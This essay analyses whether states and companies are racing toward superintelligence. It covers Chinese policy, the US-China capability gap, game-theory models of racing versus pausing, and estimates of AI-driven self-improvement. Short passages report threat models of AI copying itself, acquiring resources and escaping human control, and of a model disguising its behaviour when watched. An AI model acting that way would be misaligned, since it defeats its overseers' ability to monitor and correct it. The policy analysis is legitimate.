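China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. It has since concentrated on getting AI into factories, services and public administration through a programme called "AI+". Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says officials see the technology as something like electricity or the car rather than a "god-in-a-box". According to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the State Council, China's cabinet, asked on 24 October for a "steady and cautious" approach to AI in industries that employ many people, and for an assessment of the risk to jobs before officials approve large projects.

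None of this looks like a sprint toward superintelligence, but Chinese officials have thought about the possibility of one. Guidance published in 2024 under China's internet regulator said nobody could rule out that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the sequence, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI must "always remain under human control".

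The most striking warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published under the name Qing Yuan (2026), stated that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage almost word for word in *What Real-World Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called the passage the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

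The significance of that one paragraph is less certain. Jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean, more loosely, a burst of intelligence, and that the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. Much of the article concerns poorer countries' lack of access to AI, and it blames "individual countries" for damaging trust between the major powers through export controls and exclusive clubs.

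Other Chinese writers make safety a condition of progress. In *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?*, published in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Fan Yaolin (2026) argues that society should want AGI only if people can trace what it does, hold someone responsible and correct its mistakes. Fan, a researcher at an institute of the industry ministry, doubts that developers can build first and add guardrails later, because a model may disguise its behaviour when it can tell that someone is watching.

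Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, is more relaxed. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that limits should apply only to systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Chinese Experts See No Need to Slow the Development of AI*. That exception would seem to cover many of the systems that worry Fan and Qing Yuan.

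The Chinese government has refused to slow down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported its position in September, as American laboratories called for a slower pace. The warnings came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six dangers, starting with the threat to the country's political system. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. A minister who sees a rival's models as a threat to the power grid and the telephone network has a reason to want equally strong models, whatever he thinks about superintelligence.

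China's spending gives little support to the idea of a national sprint. American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by Zee News. That comparison leaves out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated 15 times as much into AI companies between 2000 and 2023 as Chinese private investors did in 2025 alone. Even if the funds had spent all of that in ten years and kept going at the same rate, American private investment would still be about nine times China's private and state investment combined. But low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because American law often prevents Chinese companies from buying the chips they most want.

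### How far apart the countries are

Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The previous edition calculated the gap from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure came from the same kind of rating, on which leading models score about 1,500, the American model was roughly 40 points ahead and would win about 56% of such votes, a difference most users would barely notice. American institutions also produced 59 notable models in 2025, while Chinese institutions produced 35.

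In September, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put the American lead at "several months" and said that American companies also had more computing power to run their models. The lead may be smaller in cyber capabilities. Colville reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important test, although the developers had removed dangerous data from its training. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The *Jensen Huang Panic* column says the American lead is widening but gives no measurement.

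These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. When people vote between two answers, they reward clear and agreeable writing, which a trailing company can teach its model by training it on the leader's output. Such votes are weak evidence of whether a model can do a week of independent research. A gap in months depends on which American release one counts from, and all public comparisons leave out unreleased models. A company's model can also match a rival's on a test even if the company lacks the computing power to run millions of copies. In a race that depends on AI improving AI, unreleased models and computing power probably matter more than votes, and by those measures the American lead is probably larger than 2.7% suggests.

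Catching up is also different from going first. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, said that Chinese teams could usually reproduce a method within months once somebody had shown that it worked. He thought China might lack enough people willing to take very risky bets on untried methods, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). If he is right, the gap could stay at a few months for years without China ever leading. Its size would then reflect how quickly ideas spread, and would be weak evidence of how hard anyone is trying to be first.

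### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in "The most dangerous fiction" that the race between the two states is largely an American narrative. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with "When the chips are down", a paper about the role of technology companies. One of the co-authors sets out the argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

According to that account, American fears began with China's 2017 plan, and companies soon found them useful. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free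 world's very survival" was at stake. He then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." By the same account, Americans misread what China was trying to do.

The dispute over chip sales supports the co-authors on one point, because both Nvidia and its opponents justified their positions by the need to beat China. An argument that people can use equally well to defend opposite policies probably has little influence on either. But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and the co-authors accept that some advocates sincerely believe this one. Showing that the race is a fiction would require evidence about China, which the history of American lobbying doesn't provide.

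The evidence about China supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view less than it did when he wrote. Rendall and colleagues cite his essay when they suggest that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, but *Qiushi* no longer dismisses it that way. Z.ai is raising billions of dollars partly to build AI that trains itself, and a DeepSeek engineer calls his work an arms race. Ferguson thinks only financial and physical constraints limit the race between companies and the race between superpowers.

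Most of this evidence, however, concerns Chinese companies, and Jacquesthibs has the impression that they now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The Chinese government, which warns of losing control of AI but keeps promoting its use in factories, may simply want the benefits of a technology it considers dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore still has a fairly strong case that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence, but a weak case that Chinese companies aren't racing.

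Rendall and colleagues agree with him about China so far, but they warn that people who believe in a race can start one even if none exists yet. The United States restricts China's access to chips because it expects China to race. China sees this as an attempt to hold it back and builds its own chips and models, which Americans then take as proof that they were right. Some of this has already happened. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, says China worries that "security" may be used to restrict its technological development, and Qing Yuan makes much the same complaint in *Qiushi*.

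Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days of DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said people were calling it a "Sputnik moment" for AI. The original Sputnik helped set off the false alarm over a missile gap. The alarm was better founded this time because DeepSeek's model was real and good, but the model showed what a Chinese company could do, not what the Chinese government wanted.

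### A verdict for each sign

The companies come closest to racing toward superintelligence. The American government talks as if it is in a race, but its actions fit that description less consistently. China's government is competing hard in AI, but there is little sign so far that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

| Sign | Companies | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
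| Aim of being first | Yes for the leading American laboratories; Chinese ones increasingly pursue self-improving AI | Yes for AI in general; unclear for superintelligence in the narrow sense | To lead in AI by 2030, with the emphasis on its use |
| Spending that tracks a rival's | Budgets rise together, but customer demand could explain it | Small beside what companies spend | Far below American levels, partly for want of chips |
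| Secrecy | Strong at OpenAI and Anthropic; many Chinese developers publish their models | Restricts chips, but has not taken over the laboratories' security | Promotes open models |
| State mobilisation | Does not apply | Export controls and a new Super Intelligence Force, but no known crash programme | A national drive to adopt AI, but no known crash programme |
| Caution given up for speed | Mixed: some delays, but leaders want to slow down only together | Yes: Trump rejects a slowdown in order to stay ahead | Rejects a slowdown, but mainly for the sake of development |

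The entries for China's government are the least certain, because a secret programme would leave few public traces. The best evidence of one, such as unexplained chip purchases or leading researchers disappearing from public life, is more likely to reach intelligence agencies than outside analysts.

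## Why a rival may race although it fears the result

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have both acknowledged dangers in AI, and both their governments have refused to slow down. These positions can be consistent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical American government that thinks a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. The same government believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would leave the United States facing either the same catastrophe or total Chinese military dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will prefer the 10% risk and build the superintelligence.

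The decision would change if the government weighed the outcomes differently. If the whole 20% were Chinese dominance, with no risk of extinction, a government that thought extinction more than twice as bad as dominance would hold back. China's intentions would also matter, and Chinese leaders may be making the same calculation about the United States. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this situation in several ways.

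### Three games

In the tables below, states A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

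| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. A mere promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

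In the trust game, also called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share a stag, but a hunter who waits for one while the other chases hares goes hungry.

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rival states may each prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. Each will then hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The two can therefore end up racing even though both want restraint, because each doubts that the other will hold back.

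In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis published a classic analysis of the dilemma in 1978. The table shows one version, in which A wants mutual restraint but believes that B wants to win. It lists A's real preferences beside those that A attributes to B.

| Security dilemma, as A sees it | B holds back | B races |
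|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A expects B to race whatever happens, so A races too, because holding back while B races would leave it with 1. But A may be wrong about B. If B also wants restraint and has the same suspicion about A, both will race. Abraham and colleagues note that this happens most easily when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. For example, a state can use AI that finds software flaws to fix its own power grid or to attack another state's.

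People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing in that form and rejects it, arguing in part that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The prisoner's dilemma excludes this possibility because each side compares its options while holding the other's choice fixed. If American racing would cause China to race, the United States has to compare mutual restraint with mutual racing, and mutual restraint is better in all three tables.

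### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also take more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work builds on it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

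A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

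Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, but it also endangers a project that might have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. It rises because each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so it has less to lose by making its own project riskier. Halving the enmity lowers the probability to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

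Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two fully hostile teams with µ = 2, which makes skill matter more, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows anything about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the probability is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both teams also know each other's capability, it is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

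Both findings have exceptions. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% under full knowledge and 78% when each team knows only about itself. In the second case, adding teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many competitors.

The finding about knowledge depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, which weakens it as an argument for secrecy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that rule so that a weaker state might win by luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and they found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but drop precautions if they are close.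 On balance, making capabilities public was riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races.

The atomic bomb illustrates the benefit of knowing a rival's prospects. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 *Newsweek* article in which Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, so the models give no general reason to hide progress or to publish it.

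### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fully hostile teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. That is a strange assumption if the disaster might be human extinction, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed it. Their preprint gives the most explicit account of when a self-interested state would stop. (Two of the seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe.)

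Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has six quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and is zero when the states are equal.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the stronger side almost always wins.
- *s* is the probability that a winner which raced avoids disaster. A winner which paused always avoids it.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if coming second is just as good to 1 if the winner takes everything.
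- *C* is the cost of disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ is the boost in speed from racing.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If *W* = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and *C* = 2 would mean that a disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), which is 50% when Δ is zero. If a state races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning are multiplied by e<sup>B</sup>. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster. If σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5. A state that races while an equal rival pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

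A state then has to weigh that gain against the added danger. When the two are equally strong, it will pause if its rival also pauses, provided that

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × 0.5 − 1.

This is the cooperation threshold. To pause whatever the rival does, the state needs

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × 0.5 − 1,

which is the unilateral threshold.

With *W* = 1, the cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. The possible values therefore fall into three ranges: below 1.6, between 1.6 and 8.9, and above 8.9.

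When *C* is below 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 1, for example, if its rival pauses, a state expects a payoff of 0.57 from racing but only 0.5 from pausing too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption.

When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust game. At *C* = 3, if the rival pauses, pausing yields 0.5 and racing 0.33, so a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. If the rival races, pausing yields −0.19 and racing −0.03, so a state that expects a race will join it, even though both states would much prefer that both pause.

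Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because it prefers an 18% chance of winning safely to an even chance of winning in a way that might end in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this Safe Harmony, and it doesn't require the states to trust each other.

More uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ is 0.2, *B* falls to 0.75 and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Luck then has more influence on who wins, so cutting corners helps less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their equations, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. A large σ therefore corresponds to an indecisive race in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

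A lead changes the two sides' incentives in opposite directions. For unequal states, the 0.5 in each formula becomes the probability that the rival would win if both made the same choice. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader faces a 12% chance that its rival would win, and the laggard faces an 88% chance.

| Situation (*s* = 0.85) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
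| Equal strength, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| Equal strength, σ = 0.2, *W* = 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal strength, σ = 0.1, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 | any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, because it can slow down and still be the favourite. The laggard will race against a pausing leader as long as *C* is below about 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those two costs, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader's caution reduces the total risk of disaster from 15% to about 6%, but it gives the less careful side a real chance of winning.

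A lead can make restraint more likely. Once *C* is above 3.6, the leader is certain to pause, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. If the states were equal, a pause would not be certain until *C* reached 8.9.

Two other works support parts of this picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who must always be safe or always unsafe face the same three possibilities. Only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, only safe play is stable above 92%, and either can last between those levels. The paper also finds that falling behind drives unsafe development, which fits the laggard's behaviour. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

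### Is racing self-defeating?

Abraham and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a simpler model. In it, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B* (unrelated to the boost above). Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

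A country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared loss *c*, and a trust game if it is smaller. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so a shared loss of 2 would not stop the race but a loss of 3 could.

In this model, however, no value of *c* is high enough to make a country hold back once its rival has accelerated, because both countries will suffer *c* anyway and the second might as well try to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful country prevents the disaster if it wins, so it has a reason to stay careful even while its rival races. A country's reason to hold back therefore depends on whether its restraint can make the world safer when others show none.

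*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the bleakest position, arguing that a catastrophe both sides would suffer cancels out of their calculations and leaves only the fear that the other will be first. That would be true if disaster were equally likely whatever one side did. But if restraint makes disaster less likely, the shared harm does not cancel out, and if it is large enough, it can outweigh the fear of losing the race.

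Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, they say, a state would have to get past three dangers to win. Its rivals might attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, an AI that suddenly became capable enough to overpower every other military would be unusually hard to control. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

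Secrecy would not solve the first problem. If spies can steal the project's results, rivals will keep up and the lead will disappear, but if the results stay secret, rivals will have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that either side would risk losing by spending time on safety.

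Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust game, and they assign values to its outcomes. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

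The one-in-nine figure holds only if being left behind is little worse than a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If that outcome scored −100 instead of 0 and the other numbers stayed the same, a state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back. They could reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad, since it may bring war or extinction. How much trust states need depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race, and no one has a good way to measure that.

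A state's choice depends just as much on what follows a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause still develop superintelligence, but safely, and one of them still wins. For a state that considers defeat as bad as extinction, *C* is zero, and a pause between equals offers only an even chance of avoiding the worst outcome. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, such a state would prefer to pause only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 50%.

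Katzke and Futerman consider a different kind of restraint, in which nobody builds superintelligence. A state that wants only to survive would then have everything it wants, so even a small risk from racing would be a reason not to race. Their argument is persuasive for a permanent or very long halt between states that mainly want security, but much weaker for a short pause or for a government that wants supremacy for its own sake. It also does not cover a government that wants better AI for economic growth, as they acknowledge when they distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general effort to stay ahead in technology.

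### What the equations leave out

In most of these models, countries choose only once, but real countries can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. That threat can keep both at the normal pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the normal pace benefits them more than a mutual race.

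If the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm, cooperation gets harder as AGI comes closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a cheat and the prize counts for more. However, Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk in their calculation on surveys in which researchers estimated how likely advanced AI was to have catastrophic results. The respondents were not asked how much of that danger comes from hurrying, but Roussel and colleagues attribute all of it to racing and assume that a state that pauses runs no risk. If a careful project could also lose control, pausing would prevent less harm, and a state would need a higher *C* to choose it.

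If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, with equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cooperation threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9, because there is less danger to avoid. But the unilateral threshold falls from 8.9 to 5.2, because in this model a side that gives up less safety also gains less speed.

Governments act on what they believe the cost *C* to be, whatever its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert warnings, American opinion polls, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and public concern did not stop Trump from rejecting a slowdown in 2026.

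Being the only worried state may even be a disadvantage. If two equal states, with σ at 0.1 and *W* at 1, put the cost at 10 and 1 respectively, the first pauses whatever its rival does and the second races. The worried state then has only an 18% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is still 12%. Warnings make a mutual pause more likely only if they persuade both governments.

A government is also many people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues mention the American presidential election every four years, which may reward decisions that are bad for the country later. A leader can take credit for being ahead today, while a catastrophe may come under a successor. Nor do the basic games include any way to observe what a rival is doing. In a trust game that omission is serious, because two states that would both honour a pause may never begin one if neither can see what the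 other does. (Whether inspectors could verify a pause in practice is a separate question.)

### What commercial rivalry adds

Companies earn money from each improvement in their AI, long before anyone reaches superintelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

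A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes if both firms race. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a safe pace is stable, but both firms always racing no longer is. Between these limits, either pattern can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

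In one example the hazard is 0.9, and the leading firm considers slowing down until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival will then slow down too. If the rival will keep racing, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour restraint. Self-interested companies might therefore slow down without any law, but only if each expects the other to do the same.

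The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. They lose no more from human extinction than from permanent closure, so they will accept risks that a government concerned for its citizens should refuse. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered the harm to society. Some executives surely do, but competition for customers and investors makes it expensive to act on that concern alone.

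Companies can also hide their progress, because they have new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. A longer delay lets a firm build a lead before its competitor can react. Openness is therefore valuable in their model, whereas it was often harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams there choose only once. A team that learns how close its rival is can then only adjust its own precautions, while firms that interact repeatedly can use the same knowledge to detect cheating and respond.

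The number of companies matters too. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the chance of disaster rose from 50% with two ignorant, hostile teams to 80% with five, which is roughly the number of firms Ferguson counts in the commercial race. A government could relieve much of this pressure at home by imposing the same limits on all its developers, since none would then fall behind a domestic competitor. But it would have to accept the risk that foreign companies would carry on, so it would still face the game between states.

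## How fast AI could improve AI

Being first is worth more to a company or a state if AI improves quickly afterwards. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If the best AI doubles in capability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable.

Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In practice, technology would speed up far more than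 people and institutions could, as if everyone in that century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Developers learn from mistakes by releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and fixing the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns that bigger jumps in capability between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. The size of those jumps would depend on whether research by AI kept speeding up or eventually slowed down.

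### The feedback condition

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be the total research effort that people and machines have put into it so far. In a simple model, *A* = *E*<sup>r</sup>. The exponent *r* is the number of times quality doubles when total effort doubles once.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore proportional to software efficiency, *A*.

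If *r* is 2, each doubling of quality takes about 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also makes twice as many AI researchers available, so the next one takes only 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes three. An endless series of such doublings would take only about 20 months. Quality cannot become infinite, so some limit that the formula leaves out must take effect before then.

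If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort as the last. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long as the last, so doublings get faster when *r* is above 1. The table shows how sensitive the result is to *r*, again with a first doubling of six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
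|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months |

The exponent *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. If *r* were 0.8 and the first doubling took one month instead of six, the thousandfold gain would take about two years, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

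### What the estimates rest on

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the resources devoted to improving it have grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several kinds of software. They also cite Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which accounts for other kinds of AI progress.

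In the simple model, that range runs from thousands of years to 15 months. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would accelerate. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

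A newer calculation, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), puts the return at about 1, almost exactly on the borderline. It starts from an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year, while research staff and the chips used for experiments have roughly tripled each year. The paper also lists an estimate that the computing power needed falls to a tenth every year. Substituting that figure gives a return of about 2.1, which would mean runaway growth if AI did all the research.

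Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on weak data and badly specified models. One reason to agree is that developers have always added researchers and chips together. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers exploded while the number of chips stayed the same.

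### Three loops and their delays

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a large enough stock.
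- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more factories. A new factory takes years.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and doubling the number of robots that can build robots would double their output. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. A lead of a few months would matter most in a software explosion, which is the least certain kind. The others would take longer and involve the countries that make chips and machinery.

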